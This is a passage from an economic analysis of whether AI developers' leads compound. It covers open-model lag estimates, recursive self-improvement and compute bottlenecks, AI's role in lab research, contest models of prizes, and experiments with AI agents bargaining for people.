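Ben also doesn't have to train his own model, which matters even more. If he can download one as good as Anna's, or rent hers for little more than the cost of running it, T is the same for both. Output is then proportional to the number of copies, so scale no longer raises the rate of return. Cheap copying benefits a model's owner only as long as others can't get the copies cheaply.

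### How far behind the open models are

Estimates of how quickly cheaper models catch up differ by a factor of about three. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best models overall on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. For January to May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months and a gap of 8 index points.

These two numbers are less consistent than they seem. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The four-month figure is lower partly because Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the older leader is *significantly* better. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag is six months.

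The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably more informative. But they have flaws too, because outside companies sometimes run the open models badly and OpenAI had access to some of the "private" questions. On both kinds of test, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

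In cybersecurity, the British AI Security Institute found that open models were four to seven months behind frontier models in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and an advocate of open models, used METR's data to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It also calculated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would take the lead in less than a year. The private benchmarks give little support for that, and the trends are too short to extrapolate reliably.

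In the most recent count, the engineer Sebastian Raschka took each open model's score at release and found when a closed model had first reached it. Most open models lagged by two to six months, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は*, a Japanese news summary. On 3 December 2026, the best open model scored 337 and the best closed model scored 368.

None of this directly tests the argument about low-budget developers, in which a developer with a fixed budget falls about half a year further behind every year. Open-weight developers have avoided this largely because they buy more compute every year, though they may still have less than the leaders. An open model can also be too large for the people who download it to run. Tom's Hardware notes that Kimi K3, a leading open model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that the best open model that fits on a single graphics chip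 scored 23 points below the top of the index Mozilla used. Someone limited to one chip is therefore much more than four months behind.

### Why followers keep up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete. They could invent better methods, but the leaders have more compute for experiments and can pay researchers more. They could also copy the leaders' methods, which clearly happens. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, several other companies released their own within months. But copying takes time, and the leaders can also copy their competitors.

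The third option is to train a model on the outputs of a better one, loosely called distillation. Epoch AI thinks this could reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It works less well for small models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a difficult science test. A model trained on its outputs that uses nearly as many parameters per token scored 62.1%, and a much smaller one trained the same way scored 33.8%.

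Distillation lets followers benefit from a leader's progress, so the leader partly controls λ, the rate of diffusion. A company could give rivals less to learn from by keeping its best model for itself or for selected customers, but it would then have less to sell. Epoch AI suspects the lag has stayed roughly constant because the difference in total compute hasn't changed much. It expects that American data centres and export controls on chips could widen that difference over the next two or three years. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

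### Falling prices and short leads

The price of a given capability has fallen quickly. Running a model about as good as GPT-4 cost $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs $0.40 now, according to Mozilla figures reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. The price fell 3.7-fold a year, much slower than the ninefold annual drop that Gundlach and colleagues call a conservative estimate. At the slower rate, someone with a fixed budget would still catch up with any given model, but it would take longer.

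The cost of having the *best* model, however, is rising. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which training a frontier model costs $1.5 billion in 2026 and $18 billion in 2030. Over the same period, the cost of reproducing the previous generation's capability falls from tens of millions of dollars to single-digit millions. The market therefore becomes easier to enter even as leading it becomes more expensive. These figures are projections, and they imply that frontier spending grows only about 1.9-fold a year, around half the rate in the low-budget argument.

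The leading model changes often. By the point estimates in Epoch AI's table, six models in succession held the top score between GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro's on 23 April 2026. They led for 43 days on average, and two of them led for only 14 days each. Many of the differences between their scores were well within the margin of error.

Companies held the lead much longer than individual models did. OpenAI had the top score on 222 of those 259 days and Google on the other 37. Frequent changes in the top model therefore don't show that early advantages fade, because the leading company may be replacing its own model. But a period of less than nine months is also too short to show that these advantages last.

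### A constant lag and a widening gap

A lag in months and a gap in capability can move in opposite directions. If the leader's capability grows at a steady exponential rate, the gap is

gap = growth rate × lag

Suppose a follower is always four months behind the leader. If the task length that the best models can handle doubles every seven months, the leader handles tasks about 1.5 times as long as the follower does. If it doubles every four months, the ratio is 2, and if it doubles every two months, the ratio is 4. Faster progress would widen the gap in this way whatever caused it, including AI systems that speed up research for everyone. If progress slowed, the gap would shrink without the follower doing anything to catch up faster.

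The usual way of measuring lags can also miss a recent jump by closed models. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI* that the open model GLM-5.2, with a score of 51, had matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model had reached 60. Nobody yet knew how long open models would take to reach that score, and the measured lag would not include that delay until they did.

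## Whether better AI speeds up its owner's next improvement

A follower who is four months behind could fall much further behind if the leader's AI took over the leader's research. The results of Sytsma's simulations depend heavily on this possibility, since nearly all the leads that reached 100:1 had a positive λx, meaning the technology gap widened by itself. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments. If better AI does more research and the research produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating. But the easiest improvements usually come first, so each one takes more work than the last.

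### More researchers, harder discoveries

Eth and Davidson use an imaginary AI system to illustrate how these two forces compete. The system writes one research paper a month on fixed hardware. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of copies keeps doubling.

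If the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this series continued forever, it would fit infinitely many doublings into eight months, so some physical limit has to end it. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

Outside this toy example, Eth and Davidson define the returns to research, r, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Software covers everything that improves AI apart from hardware, and a doubling is any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. Once AI does all the research and the stock of hardware is fixed, progress accelerates by itself if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 3 and a first doubling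 in 30 days, the next three take about 19, 12 and 8 days. With r = 0.7, those three take 41, 55 and 74 days, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

Researchers can estimate r by comparing past software progress with growth in the number of people working on it. Epoch AI's central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (90% range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for chess programs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of the fields Epoch studied. They raise its range to about 1–4 because such estimates leave out much of what developers gain after the initial training and from entirely new abilities. They then lower it to about 0.5–2 because past researchers got more hardware every year and the AI researchers in this scenario would not.

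They put the chance of self-sustaining acceleration under these conditions at 30–60%. Both adjustments rest mostly on judgement, and either could move an estimate of 1.4 across the threshold or well away from it. Davidson and Houlden's later model, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, also allows for how far software is from its limits and for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel.

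### When experiments run short

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its models. As an invented example, suppose labour and experiments matter equally, and AI multiplies research labour by ten while compute for experiments stays the same. If labour can fully replace experiments, research effort rises 5.5-fold. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, it rises 3.2-fold, and if the elasticity is 0.5, it rises only 1.8-fold. In that last case, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort, so better AI would soon add almost nothing to research and improvements would stop compounding.

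Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They called the findings inconclusive in a later paper they co-wrote. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If small experiments are enough, more efficient software reduces the compute each one needs, so a developer can run more of them on the same chips. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But if new methods need testing at nearly full scale, much of the compute saving disappears.

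Training time is another constraint, because each new system has to be trained before it can do research. Eth and Davidson think this would probably delay an acceleration without preventing it, since developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run takes two months and every run takes 90% as long as the one before, even infinitely many runs would take only 20 months in total. But using efficiency gains to shorten training leaves less for improving the systems, so r has to be further above 1 for progress to accelerate.

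AI may also help with only some of the research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, and note that several observers think agents so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. If AI can improve only one half of the training process, even reducing the resources that half needs to zero would only double the efficiency of the whole. The growth spurt would end when the other half accounted for nearly all the resources used. Acceleration could also stay confined to skills that are easy to check, such as optimising code, and a system that got much better at those might be no better at pricing Anna's insurance.

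### How strong the feedback is now

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI did all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, including Trammell, Whitfill and Wu, examines whether the loop is already strong enough while people still do much of the work. They say acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. This requires

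return to research × research gained from better AI × AI capability gained from better algorithms > 1

All three terms are elasticities. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, so the economists set the return to research at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index has to increase research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

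The economists estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. Meeting the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be at most 4% per point.

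But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but each of those last four would have added 17%. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is rising and don't rule out that it will soon cross the threshold.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. One of the listed estimates is tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7% and reverse the conclusion. But threefold fits the index better, because tenfold progress would add 15 points a year through algorithms alone, and OpenAI needed more than eight months to gain eight points from all sources between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

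A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. With a 9% return, a 1% improvement in algorithms increases research effort by about 0.56%, which leads to further improvements. If the elasticities stayed constant and outside inputs kept growing, algorithms would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as without the loop. Sustaining that pace would require the outside inputs to keep growing.

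Whitfill and Cunningham wrote in a note for METR (2026) that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a slight feedback to fully autonomous development. This makes forecasts hard to compare. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Experts surveyed in August 2025 gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. These forecasts could all be right, because an AI that does all the research may still find each discovery harder than the last.

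### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures about AI in their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from chatbots, whose code snippets people copied by hand, to agents that can write and edit entire files. The economists take two of the Anthropic figures below from that account. The last row comes from a chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog from a September 2026 OpenAI report.

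| Measure | Reported change | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: productivity gain from Claude, by staff's own estimate | About 4-fold | People may misjudge their own speed |
| Anthropic: lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | More code isn't necessarily more progress |
| Anthropic: research decisions on which Claude beat human researchers | From 50% for models of 2025 to 64% in April 2026 | Choosing well is only one part of research |
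| OpenAI: share of research compute that runs internal coding agents | 100-fold in six months, reported in July 2026 | Measures use and not results |
| OpenAI: daily AI spending by the median researcher | From almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | Also depends on the price of the model |

The share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less, since no share can exceed 100%, so the increase is less dramatic than it sounds. Still, it shows that OpenAI came to consider coding agents worth far more of its scarce compute. Spending $600 a day would come to $150,000 over 250 working days, and a company would hardly spend that much on a tool it found useless. But neither figure shows how much sooner the next model arrived.

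Gains in coding speed also overstate gains in research speed. If coding takes half the time of a project and AI makes it eight times as fast, the project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has run into this problem because people there can't review code as fast as Claude produces it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

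### Whether the leader keeps the gain

Even if AI research accelerates, the leader pulls away only if others can't use the results. Suppose Anna and Ben now each develop their own AI from the same starting point, but Anna's research is twice as productive. The table compares fast progress that Ben can copy with slow progress that Anna keeps secret. The numbers are invented, and growth compounds continuously.

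| | Anna's own progress | Ben's own progress | Half-life of the gap from copying | Ratio after 5 years | Ratio after 20 years | Ratio after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and open | 200% a year | 100% a year | 4 months | 1.6 : 1 | 1.6 : 1 | 1.6 : 1 |
| Slow and secret | 10% a year | 5% a year | No copying | 1.3 : 1 | 2.7 : 1 | 12 : 1 |

In the fast case, the gap stops growing once Ben gains as much from copying as he loses through slower research, but in the slow case it keeps growing.

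This example assumes a steady pace, and acceleration makes catching up harder. Suppose a rival perfectly copies the AI system whose first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, but always one month late. After two months the leader is ahead by one doubling, or 2:1. After seven months the leader has completed seven doublings and the rival four, so the lead is 8:1, although the rival is still only one month behind.

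The returns to research also determine how fast a follower has to copy. Suppose two developers have the same hardware and have automated all their research. When r is above 1, the one whose software is 1% better improves it (1 − 1/r)% faster, so 1 − 1/r plays the part of θ in the rule for Anna and Ben. A small lead then widens if

half-life of the gap from copying > doubling time of software ÷ (1 − 1/r)

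With r = 1.4 and software that doubles every six months, followers keep up if copying alone would halve the gap in less than 21 months. If software doubles every month, copying would have to halve the gap in less than three and a half months. If r is below 1, the leader's extra software doesn't make up for the greater difficulty of its remaining discoveries, and a small lead shrinks even without copying.

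Secrecy can also slow the leader down. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models several laboratories that learn from each other. He divides how much each improvement helps further research by how much harder that research has become, and progress amplifies itself when this ratio is above 1. Suppose three laboratories each have a ratio of 0.6 from their own work and gain 0.3 from each of the other two. Acceleration would die out in each laboratory alone, but together they reach 1.2. The sharing that makes acceleration possible also helps followers keep up.

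In Burtsev's simulation of closed laboratories, small differences accumulate and the laboratories diverge. His simulated open network takes 2.8 years to get from an assumed threshold for AGI to one for superintelligence, while the closed laboratories take 6.1 years, even though the network puts 20% less effort into research. He chose the parameters for illustration, so the simulations show that openness can outweigh extra effort, not that it would.

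### How research gains leak out

Google didn't keep its early advantage in modern AI. It invented the key technologies, but OpenAI surprised it by turning them into ChatGPT, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. Google researchers had published the design behind today's language models in 2017, so rivals didn't have to rediscover it. Developers have since become more secretive, but rivals can still imitate their methods or train on their models' outputs.

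Released models also remained close in performance while progress was fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other in March 2026 on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. A model with a 25-point lead over another would win about 54% of the votes between them. But Arena is a poor test of the ability to do AI research, and it can't rank models that developers keep to themselves.

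Staff who change employers carry methods with them, but this doesn't always help followers. Second Thoughts describes xAI as a weak competitor that keeps losing key people and is handing its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. If researchers and chips move from weaker developers to stronger ones, the gap widens. None of these cases shows what share of a research speed-up a leader would keep, which Sytsma assumed to be a quarter.

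A developer can also get a head start by using its best model internally before releasing it. In the OpenAI chart, spending per researcher stayed around $150 a day until late July 2026, when it began to climb steeply. Willison guesses that this was when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. A head start of the same length gives a larger lead when progress is faster.

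## Whether payoffs depend on being better than rivals

A developer who is four months ahead can outspend rivals later only if the lead brings in more money now. In the example of Anna and Ben, a system that was 1% more capable raised the rate of return by 0.5%. That figure was invented, and the real one depends on the kind of work. A farmer gains slightly more from a slightly better weather forecast, but a company whose bid is slightly better than its rivals' can win a whole contract. If enough income depends on beating rivals, a lead could keep paying even while each extra dollar of compute buys a smaller advantage.

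### Why the best performer can take most of a market

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen asked why a few performers earn enormous sums while others nearly as good earn little. He argued that customers don't accept quantity in place of quality, since several mediocre concerts don't add up to one great one. Performers can also serve a much larger audience with little extra effort, because a recording takes the same work whether a thousand people buy it or a million. The best singer can therefore sell to almost everyone, and income rises much faster than talent. Alfred Marshall, writing before radio, had expected singers' incomes to stay limited because only so many people could hear one voice.

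An AI system can serve a whole market in the same way if its owner has enough chips to run the copies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna and Ben also sell medical diagnoses. A correct diagnosis is worth $1,000 to a patient, Anna's system is right 96% of the time and Ben's 95%, and each diagnosis costs $1 to run. Ben can't charge less than $1 without losing money. Anna's extra percentage point is worth $10 to a patient, so she can charge just under $11 and every patient will still choose her. With ten million patients, she makes about $100 million in profit and Ben makes nothing.

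Her profit still depends on how much better her system is. If the two systems improve to 99.6% and 99.5% accuracy, she keeps every patient but makes only about $10 million. Even when Rosen's effect gives the leader the whole market, the leader's profit shrinks as accuracy approaches its maximum and the gap between the systems narrows.

### Being good and being better than someone else

A patient benefits from a correct diagnosis whether or not another system is better. But in a lawsuit, one side's gain is the other's loss, and if both sides' lawyers become twice as good, neither side is more likely to win. The same is largely true of haggling over a price, or of trading, where the first firm to spot a mispriced share takes the profit. In contests like patent races, the prize doesn't shrink when the competitors become more evenly matched. The winner's patent is worth the same whether the runner-up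 was a year behind or a day.

Many businesses mix the two, including insurance. Suppose half of all homeowners cost an insurer $500 a year in claims and the other half cost $1,500. Ben's system can't tell them apart, so he charges everyone $1,000 and breaks even. Anna's system can, so she offers a $900 policy to the homeowners who cost $500. They all switch to her, and she makes $400 on each. Ben keeps the other half, who pay $1,000 and cost $1,500. His system is still as accurate as before, and he loses money only because hers is better. But if his system could also tell the groups apart, competition would bring each group's price to the cost of its claims, and her advantage would disappear.

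### A contest for a fixed prize

Economists often describe a contest with a formula that Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study competition for political favours. If Anna's capability is A and Ben's is B, then

Anna's share of the prize = A^m ÷ (A^m + B^m)

The power m is the decisiveness of the contest, or how strongly a small edge in capability raises a side's share of the prize. If the prize is indivisible, the share is the probability of winning it. At m = 0, capability makes no difference and each side gets half. If Anna is 10% more capable than her rival, she gets 52% at m = 1, 55% at m = 2, 72% at m = 10 and 99% at m = 50. Luck lowers m, so m can be small even for a patent, which goes entirely to one side, if the better laboratory often loses by chance. Similarly, a good lawyer may still lose a case with bad facts.

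Suppose Anna and Ben repeatedly compete for the same prize, and each spends all their winnings from one round on AI for the next. Capability is proportional to spending raised to the power a, the elasticity of capability to spending. The ratio of their winnings is then the ratio of their spending raised to the power a × m, so each round multiplies the logarithm of their spending ratio by a × m. A lead widens if this product is above one and fades if it is below one. The table starts with Anna spending 10% more than Ben.

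| a | m | a × m | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.21 : 1 | 1.46 : 1 | 2.14 : 1 | 4.59 : 1 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.15 : 1 | 1.24 : 1 | 1.38 : 1 | 1.62 : 1 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.06 : 1 | 1.03 : 1 | 1.02 : 1 | 1.01 : 1 |

In the top row, Ben would probably give up before long. If the prize is $100 million, after four rounds he has about $18 million to spend on the next contest and can expect to win back less than $5 million.

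A contest can make up for weak returns to compute only if it is decisive enough. The growth rates in METR's data on task length implied an a of about 0.49, so a lead would widen if m were above roughly 2. For a test that both systems have nearly mastered, m would have to be enormous.

The product a × m also determines θ, which measures how an owner's growth rate rises with wealth. If both owners put the same share of their wealth into the contest, their winnings are proportional to wealth to the power a × m. Winnings per dollar of wealth are then proportional to wealth to the power a × m − 1, so θ is a × m − 1. If m is zero, both owners win the same sum and θ is −1. A fixed prize therefore starts out favouring the poorer owner, because an owner with twice the wealth has to win twice as much to keep the ratio at 2:1.

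### Outside money, new rivals and separate prizes

The table assumes that last round's winnings are the only source of money. Suppose instead that the prize is $100 million, a is 1 and m is 2, and investors give each side another $20 million every round regardless of results. Anna's 1.1:1 lead then reaches only 1.5:1 after four rounds and settles at about 4.8:1, which makes it a bounded gap. If investors give each side $50 million or more, the lead shrinks. In general, a small lead widens only if

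a × m × share of spending paid for by winnings > 1

But investors may prefer to fund the winner. If they supplied all the money and divided it in proportion to the square of each side's past winnings, the gap would be multiplied by 2 × a × m each round. With a = 0.3 and m = 2, the multiplier is 1.2, so a lead that would have faded grows instead.

The top position is open to anyone with enough outside money, but a new competitor can take much of the leader's income without helping the old follower. After four rounds in the top row of the table, Anna can expect about 95% of the next prize. If a company enters that matches her budget and has equally good methods, her share falls to 49% and Ben's falls from 4.5% to 2.3%.

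When there are several separate prizes, a weaker competitor can specialise in one. Merton suggested that a poorer university could win in a single field by concentrating on it. In the formula, suppose a is 1, m is 10 and Anna can spend twice as much as Ben. Ben would get about 0.1% of a single prize. If there are two prizes of half the size and Anna divides her money equally, Ben can match her on one by spending all of his money there, which gets him a quarter of the total. This fails if Anna notices and moves her money to the contested prize. Specialising works better when each market needs its own data and experience, because the leader in one market can't quickly buy the same advantage in another. If Anna leads in home insurance and Ben leads by as much in an equally large market for ship insurance, each can come to dominate their own market while their total winnings remain equal.

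### When agents of unequal strength bargain

Bargaining is the easiest of these contests to test experimentally, since AI agents can negotiate for buyers and sellers. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models haggle over a sample of 50 real products, from electronics to cars and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The researchers tested five buyer budgets for each product, and every model played both roles against every other model in negotiations of up to 30 rounds.

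To measure the disadvantage of having a weak agent, one study compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals between DeepSeek-R1 and a weaker model. The comparison used 39 cases in which every pairing reached an agreement.

| Weaker model | Average price when it sold | Average price when it bought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.1% lower | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6% lower | 2.1% higher |
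| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.9% lower | 1.1% higher |

Zhu and colleagues describe this as weak sellers earning 9.5% less on average, but the percentages are of the price, not the profit. If a car costs the dealer $16,000 and sells for $20,000, a 9.5% lower price cuts the dealer's $4,000 profit by $1,900. The average price in these deals was about $1.4 million, so the result mostly reflects house sales.

The weaker models also made outright mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in about 8% as a seller. Some buying agents told the seller how much they could spend and then accepted a price above retail. Richer users could also get worse deals because agents that could easily afford the asking price tended to stop haggling early. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest.

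The experiment had no human customers, so it can't show whether people would notice a bad deal. Its models were also very unequal. GPT-3.5 is about two years older than DeepSeek-R1, and the Qwen models are small enough to run on a personal computer. A gap of a few months between two leading models might make much less difference.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a more realistic difference, between its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. In December 2025, 69 employees each got $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded on the company's internal chat system without asking them for approval. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs everyone had Opus, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Haiku. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and people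 exchanged their belongings to complete its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller (13% of the average price of about $20), and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer (12%). Both differences were statistically significant. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was, with the same human buyer and seller. Because the completed deals weren't a random sample, Anthropic warns that the price differences may be overstated if Opus agents were better at finding promising deals.

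The participants hardly seemed to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got in the Opus run and 11 preferred the Haiku run. That split is close to even and the sample is small, so it doesn't show whether people could tell the difference. If people don't notice losses of this kind, followers will have less reason to switch to a better agent, which will weaken one of the forces that close gaps.

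A third experiment suggests that the person who gives the instructions matters. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write one strategy for an AI agent buying a used Toyota and another for an agent selling it. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could get a similar car for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. People earned a bonus based on how much their agents won. Everyone had the same goal and could test their instructions before submitting them. According to *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated buyers, 299 people took part and another 304 negotiated directly with each other for comparison.

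*Agentic Interactions* (2026) found that results were at least as unequal when everyone had an AI agent as when people negotiated for themselves. According to eLLMo, the variance was 16.5% higher, so a typical result was only about 8% further from the average. The economists call the skill of getting an agent to do what one wants "machine fluency" and see it as a possible new source of inequality. People's measured traits, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation in results. Imas's slides on the study describe the effect of using better models as "not much of a difference".

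Anthropic found almost the reverse. The model mattered, but telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. The two results are compatible because aggressiveness is only one feature of a prompt, and Anthropic's participants gave a short interview instead of writing a detailed strategy. The capability gap between Haiku and Opus may also have been larger than the gaps between the models that Imas and colleagues compared. In MIT Sloan's account of an international negotiation competition in February 2025, agents with warm instructions tended to get better outcomes than cold or ruthless ones.

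Whether an edge compounds depends a lot on whether it comes from the model or from the instructions. A richer owner can buy a better model, but skill at writing instructions doesn't necessarily come with wealth, and anyone who sees a good prompt can copy it for free. The three experiments measured single rounds of bargaining, in which nobody reinvested the winnings in a stronger agent. They show that unequal agents can get unequal deals, but they don't establish the value of a × m.

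### Access, quality and number

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, offer a framework for the ways in which agents can give some people an advantage over others. They distinguish three dimensions:

- availability, meaning whether someone can get an agent at all and knows how to use it
- quality, which includes the agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, disposition and access to other software
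- quantity, meaning how many agents someone can run at once.

They argue that agents differ from earlier technology in two ways. Someone with many agents is more like the manager of a large workforce than a person with a better tool. Agents also compete directly with other people's agents, so one person's better agent can make another person worse off, as in the bargaining experiments.

Of these dimensions, quality corresponds most closely to capability in the formula. Quantity can make up for lower quality, since several limited agents may together outperform a better one, especially if they use different models or methods. But when agents are very alike, their work overlaps, so each additional one adds less. A law firm with a thousand copies of the same agent could search far more documents than a firm with ten, but it would not necessarily think of a hundred times as many arguments. So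 a rich owner may get diminishing returns from spending on more agents as well.

Having an agent at all can matter more than either. An ordinary customer without one may have to bargain with a company that has thousands, and the possible scenarios in Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* include markets where only businesses or only customers have agents. Having an agent may not be enough if websites refuse to deal with it. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) describe how online platforms block agents through technical barriers and terms of service. They report that a preliminary ruling in a lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity suggests that agents may need the platform's permission as well as the user's.

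Agents could narrow some gaps if platforms did let them in. Pattison and colleagues expect agents to give ordinary people the kind of help that mostly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. Someone who could never afford a lawyer gains more from decent free legal help than a millionaire gains from slightly better help. Sharp and colleagues likewise think that cheap agents could let small companies do work that used to require a large staff. They expect access to basic agents to be broad, but inequality to continue in the most valuable uses.

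The size of a deal also affects who would pay for a better agent. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, weak buying agents lost 2%. On a $400,000 house that would be $8,000, and almost any buyer could afford to rent a better agent. On a $20 item the saving might not cover the cost, but a shop that sells millions of such items can spread the cost of a very good agent over all of them. Zhu and colleagues worry that shoppers will use small models on their phones while large merchants use powerful ones in data centres.

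### Work that isn't a contest

Most production has no fixed prize. A farmer can grow more wheat without reducing another farmer's harvest, though the extra supply may lower the price they both receive. Most shops sell at fixed prices, so a better bargaining agent gains nothing there. Even in a negotiation, dividing the gains is only part of the problem. Suppose the bike's owner valued it at $30 and the buyer valued it at $100. The sale then created $70 of value whether the price was $38 or $65, and the agent's skill decided who got $27 of it.

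Zhu and colleagues leave most of this out because they treat bargaining as a zero-sum game, in which a lower price helps the buyer exactly as much as it hurts the seller. Yet some of their agents kept arguing until they ran out of rounds, and when that prevented a worthwhile sale, both sides lost. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, compares agents with the best strategies in theory to separate the value they create from the value they concede or destroy. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), the paper behind the February 2025 competition, also draws on research that treats creating value and claiming it as different skills.

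More capable agents could therefore make both sides richer by finding trades that people would never have bothered to arrange. In Anthropic's experiment, most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Participants whose agent was Haiku got worse prices than they would have with Opus, but they may still have been better off than if they had kept their unwanted belongings. These gains can raise everyone's income while widening the gap between them, so they count more against the fear that weaker parties will become poorer than against the claim that leaders will pull away.

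The effect of contests on the gap depends on how much income comes from them. Suppose Anna and Ben get a tenth of their income from contests, and the rest from production that pays both the same rate of return. If a × m is 2, θ is 1 for the contests and zero for production, so the overall θ is about 0.1. With growth of 20% a year, Anna's lead would widen only if copying alone took more than about 35 years to halve it. If a × m is 0.6, the overall θ is about −0.04, and the contests slightly help Ben catch up. But a tenth may be too low if AI makes ordinary goods very cheap in the future while patents, court judgments and well-placed land remain as scarce as now.

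## Whether large fortunes keep outgrowing small ones

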